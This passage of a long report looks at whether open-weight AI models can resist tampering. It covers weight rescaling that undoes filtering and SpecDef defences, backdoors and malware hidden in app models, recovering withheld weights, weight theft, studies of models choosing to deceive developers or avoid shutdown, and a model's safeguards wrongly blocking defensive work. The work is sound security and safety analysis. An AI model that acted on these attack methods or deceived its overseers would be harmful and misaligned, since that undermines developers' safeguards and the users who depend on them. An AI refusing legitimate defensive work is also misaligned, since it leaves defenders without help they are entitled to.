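so anyone can multiply the first matrix by a number $\alpha$ and divide the second by it without changing the model's answers.

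Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (October 2026) applied this to two of the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They fine-tuned each model on 1,173 biology questions for 293 updates and set aside 100 questions for testing. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over three runs, and the median number of updates before a model first answered 60% of the training questions correctly.

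| Model | Weights | Training questions | Held-out questions | Updates to 60% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | As released | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered | Rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |
| Filtered | As released | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered | Rescaled to learn fast | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |

As released, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one. Rescaling the filtered model's weights removed this difference on the training questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model's weights in the other direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, although its training data included all the biology. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* was an artefact of how the weights were scaled.

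The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. A model can memorise its training questions, so the held-out questions are a better measure of knowledge. On the held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind the released unfiltered one. With three runs and 100 questions, this gap could be chance, but so could its narrowing from nearly 15 points. If an attacker can choose the scaling, the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each model, but the team didn't try to speed up the unfiltered one. Rescaling might have put it ahead again.

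The attack was also much shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and it used multiple-choice questions instead of papers, including questions that *Deep Ignorance* had excluded because models could guess the answers. Since picking the longest option scores 46% on the full test, some of the improvement may have come from better guessing. The attack used plain gradient descent, which applies one step size to every weight. Many people fine-tune with methods that adjust the step size for each weight, and rescaling would affect those methods differently.

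The result still makes *Deep Ignorance* harder to interpret. If a change that takes almost no effort can alter which model learns faster, testing the weights as released doesn't show how long a filtered model would resist someone who rescales it first.

The same team found a larger effect after unlearning, in a very small language model. The unlearned model took 280 updates to recover a skill, and a rescaled copy with identical outputs took 25. They made this comparison with only one random seed.

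### Does missing information guarantee slow learning?

Rosati and colleagues show that even if a developer could prove that a model contains no information about a subject, it wouldn't follow that teaching the model the subject must take many updates. Their measure of information is mutual information, which is zero if observing one thing reveals nothing about another.

Their counterexample is a model with one weight, $a$. Its input $x$ is either $-1$ or $1$, it predicts $ax$, and the attacker wants it to predict $x$. The developer releases it with $a = 0$, so it always predicts 0 and its output contains no information about the right answer. The attacker's loss is

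$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - 1)^2$$

which has a gradient of $-1$ at $a = 0$. One update with a step size of 1 therefore sets $a$ to 1, and the model is right every time. A general proof that relied only on the absence of information could never guarantee more than one update.

The paper acknowledges that this task is easy to learn because the input already contains the answer. A question about a virus usually doesn't, so the example may be too easy. A real filtered model is in a somewhat similar position if it has learned enough general biology from harmless text to pick up the rest quickly. If the model can't work out an isolated fact, the attacker still has to supply it. The counterexample rules out a certain kind of guarantee, but it doesn't show that filtering is useless, and Rosati and colleagues say filtering may still slow an attack.

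Information can also remain in a model without making it much easier to attack. In another of the paper's examples, a model has one weight, which is also its prediction. The weight starts at 0, and the model trains once on a harmful example whose label is either $-1$ or $1$. With a step size of 0.1, the weight becomes $-0.1$ or $0.1$. The model then trains on 20 harmless examples with a target of 0, each of which multiplies the weight by 0.9. This leaves the weight at about $-0.012$ or $0.012$. Its sign still reveals the label, but an attacker who wants the model to predict that label must move the weight almost as far as if the model had never trained on the harmful example.

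### Slowing all further training

A developer can also use rescaling as a defence, by making a model very hard to train while leaving its answers alone. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* studies this idea. The convergence rate is how quickly training approaches its goal, and it depends on how sharply the loss curves. With a single weight $w$ and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}cw^2$, one update with step size $\eta$ gives

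$$w' = (1 - \eta c)\,w$$

If the curvature $c$ is 1 and the step size is 0.1, each update brings the weight 10% closer to its target of 0. If $c$ is 1,000, the same step size multiplies the weight by $-99$ at each update, and training diverges. To prevent this, the attacker must keep the step size below 0.002. But all the weights share that step size, so a weight with a curvature of 1 moves less than 0.2% of the way to its target at each update.

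The defence in the paper, SpecDef, deliberately creates very sharp curvature. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches vectors in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a big number, then adds layers that cancel the change. The model's outputs stay the same, but an attacker who trains it at an ordinary learning rate ruins the model.

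The researchers applied SpecDef to a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already unlearned dangerous biology. With a multiplier of 10,000, the attacks ruined the model within about 13 updates on average at every learning rate tested, and its biology score stayed near or below chance. The defence changed the model's scores on general tests by at most one point. However, SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons to publish a model's weights.

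An attacker who understands SpecDef can easily remove it by multiplying each extra layer by the matrix next to it, which gives back the original matrix. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and didn't try to hide the extra layers, because they also prove a more general limit.

Their first theorem is about where such curvature can come from. It assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the steps between the matrices don't greatly magnify small changes. Under these assumptions, a developer can make the curvature as sharp as they like, without changing the outputs, only by changing the weight matrices. The second theorem shows how an attacker can reverse this without knowing which layers the developer added. If the largest singular value is $M$, the attacker can split each of the model's $n$ matrices into $k$ smaller steps, which reduces the largest singular value to

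$$M^{1/k}$$

and requires at most $(k-1)\,n$ extra layers. A stretch of 1,000,000, for example, becomes three successive stretches of 100. The defender can multiply $M$ by a huge factor, but the attacker needs only a few more layers to cancel it.

The team applied SpecDef to all layers of a model with 360 million weights and measured how much larger an attacker would have to make the model to restore normal training. It had to be about 4 times larger for a multiplier of 100,000, 6 times larger for 1 million and 10 times larger for 10 million. In the last case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 GB and the time per update from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Increases like these might stop someone with a single consumer graphics card from attacking a large model, but they are small for an organisation that can rent computers.

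The theorems apply to defences that slow training by increasing curvature. They don't show that every possible defence must fail, and they don't cover knowledge the model never had. The paper recommends its method mainly for preventing accidental damage to a model's refusals.

### What a proof would have to bound

A proof of tamper resistance would have to hold for the best attack available, including attacks that nobody has tried. Suppose $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks that the proof covers, and an attack succeeds when it reduces the loss on harmful answers to $\epsilon$. The number of updates that the fastest attack needs is

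$$\tau = \min_{A \in \mathcal{A}}\ \min\{\,t : L(\theta_t) \le \epsilon\,\}$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ updates of attack $A$. The proof has to show that $\tau$ is large.

One way to prove resistance is to limit how much each update can lower the attacker's loss. If no update can lower it by more than $p$, and the loss starts at $L_0$, the attacker needs at least $(L_0 - \epsilon)/p$ updates to reach a loss of $\epsilon$. But $p$ has to cover every rescaling of the weights that the attacker could carry out. In the two-weight example, the first update lowers the loss by about 0.002 with weights $(0.1, 0.1)$ and by about 0.093 with weights $(1, 0.01)$, so a bound calculated for the first copy would be far too high for the second.

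The limit must also hold throughout the attack. Training changes how the model responds to later training, so measurements of the released model aren't enough. Rosati and colleagues say a proof would need to control these changes as well as the attacker's step sizes. Their own analysis gives conditions under which an attack must succeed quickly, which is easier than proving that every attack must be slow.

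Even a successful proof would cover only the attacks in $\mathcal{A}$. A bound on the number of updates doesn't apply to directional ablation, which uses no updates, or to an attacker who puts the missing information in the prompt. It also doesn't measure the work of collecting training data, where O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to help most.

### Can absence protect a value?

Leaving knowledge out of a model helps when an attacker wants that knowledge. Someone who attacks a model's values usually wants to remove something it has, such as a habit of refusing harmful requests or of telling the truth. To protect those values in the same way, the developer would have to leave out their opposites, so that the model had no tendency to comply with such requests or to deceive.

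Leaving out a behavior such as compliance or deception is much harder than leaving out a fact. The details of a dangerous experiment may appear in a small number of documents, which a filter can find. But a model learns compliance from every example of a helpful answer, and it needs the same skill to follow a harmful instruction as a harmless one. Deception is hard to leave out for a similar reason, since a model that can write a convincing liar in a story has most of what it needs to lie to a user.

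The available evidence fits this distinction. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones. Two earlier studies had found that such filtering sometimes made safety-trained models more vulnerable to certain prompts, perhaps because a model has to recognise harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering works for precise knowledge from a few sources, but not for general dispositions.

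### Putting values into pretraining

A developer who can't leave bad dispositions out might put good ones in earlier. Ji and colleagues found that models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, which suggests that values learned in pretraining would be harder to remove. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites their work to support teaching values through written documents before the usual safety training.

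Tice and colleagues tested this approach by training four models, each with 6.9 billion weights. They wrote about 4,200 questions, each describing a situation in which an AI could either act well or act badly, for instance by deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. For about 2,700 of the questions, they generated thousands of documents in which an AI faces a similar choice. One model trained on documents in which the AI chose well, and another on documents in which it chose badly. The generated documents made up about 1% of each model's training data. A third model trained on data with most discussion of AI filtered out, and a fourth on ordinary data.

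For this kind of value, adding good examples worked better than filtering out bad ones. The model trained on ordinary data picked the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering reduced this to 31%, while adding the good examples reduced it to 9%. On the other 1,500 questions, for which the team had written no documents, the good examples reduced the rate from 40% to 6%.

All four models then went through the same later training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen the good examples picked the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. Even the model that had seen the bad examples did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to correct. The test uses two-option questions about imaginary situations, so it measures what a model says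 an AI should do and gives only weak evidence of how the model would behave in use.

It is less clear how well such values survive further training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) taught models values from the first token of pretraining, then trained them further on 60,000 examples of educational chemistry text. All the models scored worse on tests of values afterwards, but the ones with early values still scored best. The early training gave no clear protection to refusals, and the attack success rate for harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry text brought the rate back to about 2%, but this would only help if the person training the model wanted to keep the refusals.

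*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed results on whether values taught between pretraining and later training last. They survive reinforcement learning in some studies, but in another they tend to disappear when developers train the model to reason, and in a third they are weaker when someone actively pressures the model.

The later training in these experiments had an ordinary purpose, so the results don't show what would happen if someone deliberately trained a model towards the opposite values or removed a direction from its activations. Tice and colleagues also found that adding the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining produced most of the benefit, so an attacker with the file might be able to copy the developer's method and weaken the good values by training the model on further documents. Nobody in these studies tried this.

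## What protection can come from outside the file?

Attackers have found ways around most of the defences built into the weights. Developers can also use protections that don't change the weights, such as signatures, filters on a server, and tests before release. Each of these stops some attackers, but few do much to stop someone who owns the machine running the model.

### Signatures

A digital signature lets users check that a model file is the one the developer released. The developer computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key that nobody else has:

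$$h = H(F), \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}},\, h)$$

Here $F$ is the file and $H$ is the hash function. The developer publishes $F$ and the signature $s$ together. Someone who downloads a file $F'$ computes its hash on their own machine and uses the developer's public key to test whether the signature fits it:

$$\mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{public}},\, H(F'),\, s)$$

Changing even one weight produces a different hash, so the signature check fails. An attacker can't make a new signature without the private key, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

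Some download sites list only a hash, which lets users detect a damaged download. However, an intruder who controls the site can replace the hash along with the file. A signature lets the user detect the replacement if the developer keeps the private key safe and the user already has the genuine public key, which may have come with the operating system.

A valid signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model behaves well. Many altered models online are openly the work of someone other than the original developer. If the uploaders signed them, users would know who made the changes but not what they were.

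Signatures protect users who want the original model against copies altered by intruders or dishonest download sites. Someone who wants to run an altered model can skip the signature check, because it runs on their own machine. Attestation can let a remote server reject an altered program, but a model that runs offline doesn't need the server.

### Altered models on other people's devices

An intruder wants the altered model to seem normal to its user. Wei and colleagues write the goal of a backdoor attack, in slightly simplified form, as

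$$\min_{F}\ \sum_i \ell\big(F(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \sum_j \ell\big(F(x_j \oplus t),\, c\big)$$

where $F$ is now the altered model and $\ell$ measures its error. The first sum trains the model to give the right answer $y_i$ to each ordinary input $x_i$. The second trains it to give the attacker's chosen answer $c$ whenever an input contains the trigger $t$. A user who tries the model on ordinary inputs sees only the behaviour that the first sum preserves.

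In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected 38,387 apps and extracted 89 models to attack. They rebuilt models in a trainable form, trained them on doctored images, and converted them back. The backdoor's trigger is a pattern too faint for people to see, and it differs from image to image, so a defender can't search for one fixed mark. On models from real apps, the attack's success rate was on average 12.5% higher than that of DeepPayload, an earlier attack that adds a visible extra branch to the network. They give the example of a security camera that works normally until the trigger appears, then reports a rifle as a mobile phone.

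Altering a model doesn't always require training. Huang and colleagues describe TYPHON, which rebuilds a phone's AI model in writable form and calculates the malicious weights directly. The altered model can perform badly or contain a backdoor, yet work well on harmless inputs. The hardest part is finding which weights to change, because there are so many and they affect one another.

An altered model can also carry ordinary malware. *MalModel* (2024) describes a way to hide malicious code in a model's weights, where security software is unlikely to look. In tests with seven models and seven malware samples, the hidden code could download files, read text message records and take screenshots. VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs on a file, detected none of the samples. The paper reports that the attack worked on 41% of apps that contained models.

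These studies measure how many apps an attacker could alter, but not how many users have installed an altered one. Getting an altered app to a victim may be hard. Huang and colleagues consider repackaging an app with malicious code impractical and detectable once the original is in use. Android, for example, rejects an update if its signature doesn't match that of the installed app. The danger is greater when users install an app from an unofficial source or download a language model from a stranger. Most of this research is on image models, but language models can hide backdoors too. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, misbehaved only after a secret phrase.

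A signature on the model file alone does not detect changes to the rest of the app. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that changes the code for resizing and rotating images before the model receives them. The model file stays the same, so its signature remains valid. To detect this attack, the developer has to sign the whole app.

Another attack plants a backdoor that stays inactive at full precision but activates when someone rounds the weights to eight bits for a phone. A developer who built on such a model might test the full-precision version, find nothing wrong, and sign the rounded version. Checking the signature would not reveal the backdoor, because the signature would be genuine, so the developer has to test the exact file that users will run.

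Some newer apps also keep training the model on the user's device. This legitimately changes the weights, so they no longer match a fixed hash. A developer could sign the original weights and store the changes separately as an add-on, but the add-on would need some other protection.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden feature that a developer adds to a model to recognise copies later. Checking for a white-box watermark requires access to the suspect model's weights, while a black-box watermark can be checked just by using the model. To create a black-box watermark, the developer adds a harmless backdoor and keeps its triggers secret, then later checks whether a suspect model gives the expected answers to them.

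*THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets an app store add black-box watermarks to finished apps. The tool takes the model out of the app, rebuilds it in writable form, calculates new values for selected weights without training, and puts the marked model back. If the store lacks suitable data, the tool makes some from a public dataset. It succeeded on 327 of 403 real apps. Most failures came from protections against repackaging and from unfamiliar decryption code.

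The team's best method for choosing the new weights produced the expected answer to over 80% of triggers in every case they tested. That is enough to identify a copy. Suppose a store tests a suspect model with 20 triggers, and the model sorts images into ten classes. A marked model should give about 16 of the expected answers. An unrelated model that matched each one with a probability of 10% would give about two, and its chance of matching ten or more is

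$$\sum_{k=10}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.1^{k}\, 0.9^{20-k} \approx 0.000007$$

This calculation assumes that the answers are independent. The watermark can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs by up to 12.76% when the app doesn't include a list of the model's labels.

A thief can make a watermark harder to read without first locating it. According to the 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues, converting a model to another framework can disturb its responses to the watermark's trigger inputs. A thief can also put the model behind code that filters its inputs or changes the form of its answers. *THEMIS* argues that a thief with access to its watermarking tool could only add a second watermark, and the first would still be detectable.

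Some marks placed in a model survive fine-tuning better than others. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models trained to answer a secret key with a chosen text still did so after later fine-tuning. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) examined marks that form a statistical pattern in everything the model writes, and found that existing methods do not withstand common changes such as fine-tuning and quantization.

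A developer who can inspect the suspect file may be able to identify its origin without a watermark, by comparing the directions of its weights with those of the original, as ArrowMatch does. A thief who knows this could scramble the weights, but the attacks on scrambled models suggest that simple scrambling wouldn't hide the origin for long.

A watermark of any kind helps only after someone has found the copy. It can then support a lawsuit against a company that sells a stolen model, or a request to take down an upload. It doesn't stop someone from running a copy at home, and a copy can keep its watermark after its refusals are removed.

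### Keeping the weights on a server

If the weights stay on a server, the provider's filters and account checks can catch some requests that the model should have refused but didn't. These checks have well-known weaknesses. WXXI News reports that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence, and that users have gotten answers from closed models by rephrasing forbidden requests, for instance as poems. But a provider that discovers such a trick can update its filter for all users at once.

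A provider can also switch a model off. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes an extreme case. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Customers lost access through no fault of their own, which shows why some want their own copy.

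Server checks can also hinder legitimate work. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, apparently a copy of a CNBC report, describes how Hugging Face responded when OpenAI models attacked it in July 2026. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CNBC that the company first tried to analyse the attack with Fable 5, but the model's safeguards couldn't distinguish its defensive work from an attack. He said the company then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and quickly contained the attack. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models for others, so it has an interest in the subject.

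**Withholding part of the model.** A compromise is to ship most of the weights and keep an essential part on the server. The withheld part can be very small. Huang and colleagues describe NNSplitter, which keeps only 0.002% of the weights secret, in protected hardware. Without them, the model's accuracy falls to 10%. The same share of a model with 8 billion weights would be 160,000 weights.

The server must not send the missing weights to the device, because the owner could copy them. It has to do that part of the calculation itself, and this can reveal the weights indirectly. Suppose the server withholds one matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows, and returns $Y = XW$ for whatever input $X$ the device sends. An attacker who collects 4,096 independent inputs as the rows of $X$ can solve for the matrix exactly:

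$$W = X^{-1}Y$$

Each token of text supplies one row, so in principle a few pages of text could be enough. The server therefore has to withhold non-linear steps as well. The attacker then has to train a substitute on recorded inputs and outputs, which takes more data and gives the provider more chance to notice. But the model no longer works offline, every token has to wait for the network, and the server receives activations that may reveal the user's text. These drawbacks remove many of the reasons for putting a model on the device.

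### Theft from the server

Thieves can still target weights on a server. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to steal them, ranging from exploiting software flaws to bribing or planting an employee. It groups attackers into five categories, from amateurs to the most capable states in top-priority operations, and describes five matching levels of security. It concludes that the highest level would probably require help from national security agencies.

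RAND's report "Securing AI Model Weights" mainly recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and making it harder to extract weights through the software that uses them. It also recommends a programme against insider threats, because an employee with legitimate access is already past many of the barriers that stop an outsider.

Some developers also limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic announced such a limit in May 2025, along with a rule that two people must approve access. At 1 MB per second, copying GPT-3's 350 GB of weights takes about four days, during which someone may notice the traffic. If a thief first rounds the weights from 16 bits to 4, it takes about one day. A 4 GB model would take little more than an hour, so the limit protects small models much less. It also doesn't stop an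 employee who carries out a disk.

### Testing for misuse before release

If outsiders can remove a model's refusals, a developer deciding whether to publish the weights needs to know what the model could do without those refusals. OpenAI tried to find out before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking exercises in a programming environment.

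The altered model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models and didn't substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The test assumes the refusals will fail, so the decision doesn't depend on tamper resistance. Another advantage is that a developer's own staff have more skill and computing power than most attackers. But OpenAI was testing its own product, which it wanted to release, and a 2025 test can't include methods invented later. An attacker may eventually get more out of the same weights by connecting them to better tools.

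Comparing a new model with those already available can also miss gradual increases in capability. If each of ten new models is only 3% more capable than the last, each increase looks small, but the tenth model is 34% more capable than the one that preceded the first. A developer can avoid this by setting a fixed limit as well, as OpenAI did with its threshold.

In their paper on open-weight risk, Casper and colleagues likewise treat deliberate tampering as part of testing a model. They list 16 unsolved technical problems in training data, training methods, evaluation, deployment, and monitoring models after release. They also urge developers to publish their methods and evaluations along with the weights, so that others can check claims that a model is safe to release.

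A good result would still be weak evidence about trained values other than refusal. Wallace and colleagues measured dangerous abilities in two fields, but they did not test whether an altered model would deceive its users or encourage someone already considering violence.

### Licences and hosting rules

A developer can forbid harmful uses in the licence that comes with the weights, as Meta does for Llama 3. The licence gives Meta grounds to sue violators, so a company with customers and assets has reason to obey it. Someone who alters a model at home has little reason to obey, since Meta can't see what they do. The licence did not stop the Financial Times from removing the refusals from Llama 3.3. OpenAI published gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows people to change the model and distribute the result.

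Hosting sites have more practical power because most people find altered models through them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as cited by WXXI News, says that sites such as Hugging Face can limit access to models trained for harmful purposes. This would mainly hinder casual users, not anyone who already has a copy or can make one from the original.

It would also be hard to apply. The safety report notes that features useful in medicine or research can also serve harmful ends, and that legitimate uses are hard to tell from malicious ones after the weights are public. The creator of the ablation program that the Financial Times tested told NPR that he is preparing to keep it available if hosting sites take down altered models. He argues that unrestricted models shouldn't be reserved for the powerful, and objects to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable.

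### The dispute over open weights

In 2026, a public dispute arose in the United States over whether to restrict open-weight models, partly because Chinese ones were gaining ground. On 22 July, more than 200 startups wrote to the government opposing a ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published an open letter, titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) in Microsoft's copy. The letter began with about 30 signatories, and Microsoft later counted more than 270.

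Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not signed by 27 July. On the same day, IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026) still described OpenAI and Anthropic as lobbying for more restrictions.

Much of the signatories' case is economic. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), open weights let organisations choose a cheaper model for simple tasks, keep control of their data, and avoid depending on one provider. The signatories also argue that open weights help security, because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, outside researchers can find and fix flaws in open models, and a few closed models would be single points of failure.

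They concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They propose better defence in response. This makes sense for cyberattacks, where a defender can use the same model to find and repair a flaw. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because nobody can protect a population against a new disease in a few days.

Critics are more concerned that nobody can recall the weights. After a demonstration of altered models for members of Congress in April, Representative Andy Ogles said he was frightened by how easily people could get such software and use it to build weapons of mass destruction. His fear goes beyond the published measurements, which show how often altered models comply but rarely whether the instructions they give would work.

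The two sides disagree most about who gains more from an unrestricted model, and nobody has measured this. Timing affects the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Security researchers told NPR that defenders who use closed models to find and repair flaws may therefore have a head start. A developer could extend that head start by delaying the release of its weights, though a competitor might release its own sooner.

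### The legal position

US officials had not restricted Chinese open-weight models by the autumn of 2026, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The administration was considering a rule that would make companies state on their websites that they use such models, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in July that the government could sanction Chinese developers if they had stolen intellectual property by training on the outputs of American models. Two House committee chairmen were also investigating companies that use Chinese models.

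These measures mostly address concerns other than tampering. People who want a tougher line on China fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models. A disclosure rule might discourage a company from using a Chinese model, but it wouldn't affect someone who removes a model's refusals on a laptop.

Rules for the most capable American models are harder to assess. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the government had not published its new framework and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. If the framework applies before release, it could affect whether a developer publishes a model's weights.

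Governments have fewer ways to control a model after its weights are released. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right points in the supply chain. A government can regulate developers, hosting sites and companies that sell access to altered models because it can identify them, but it has no comparable way to find every private copy. A rule aimed at Chinese developers would also not cover American open-weight models, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron.
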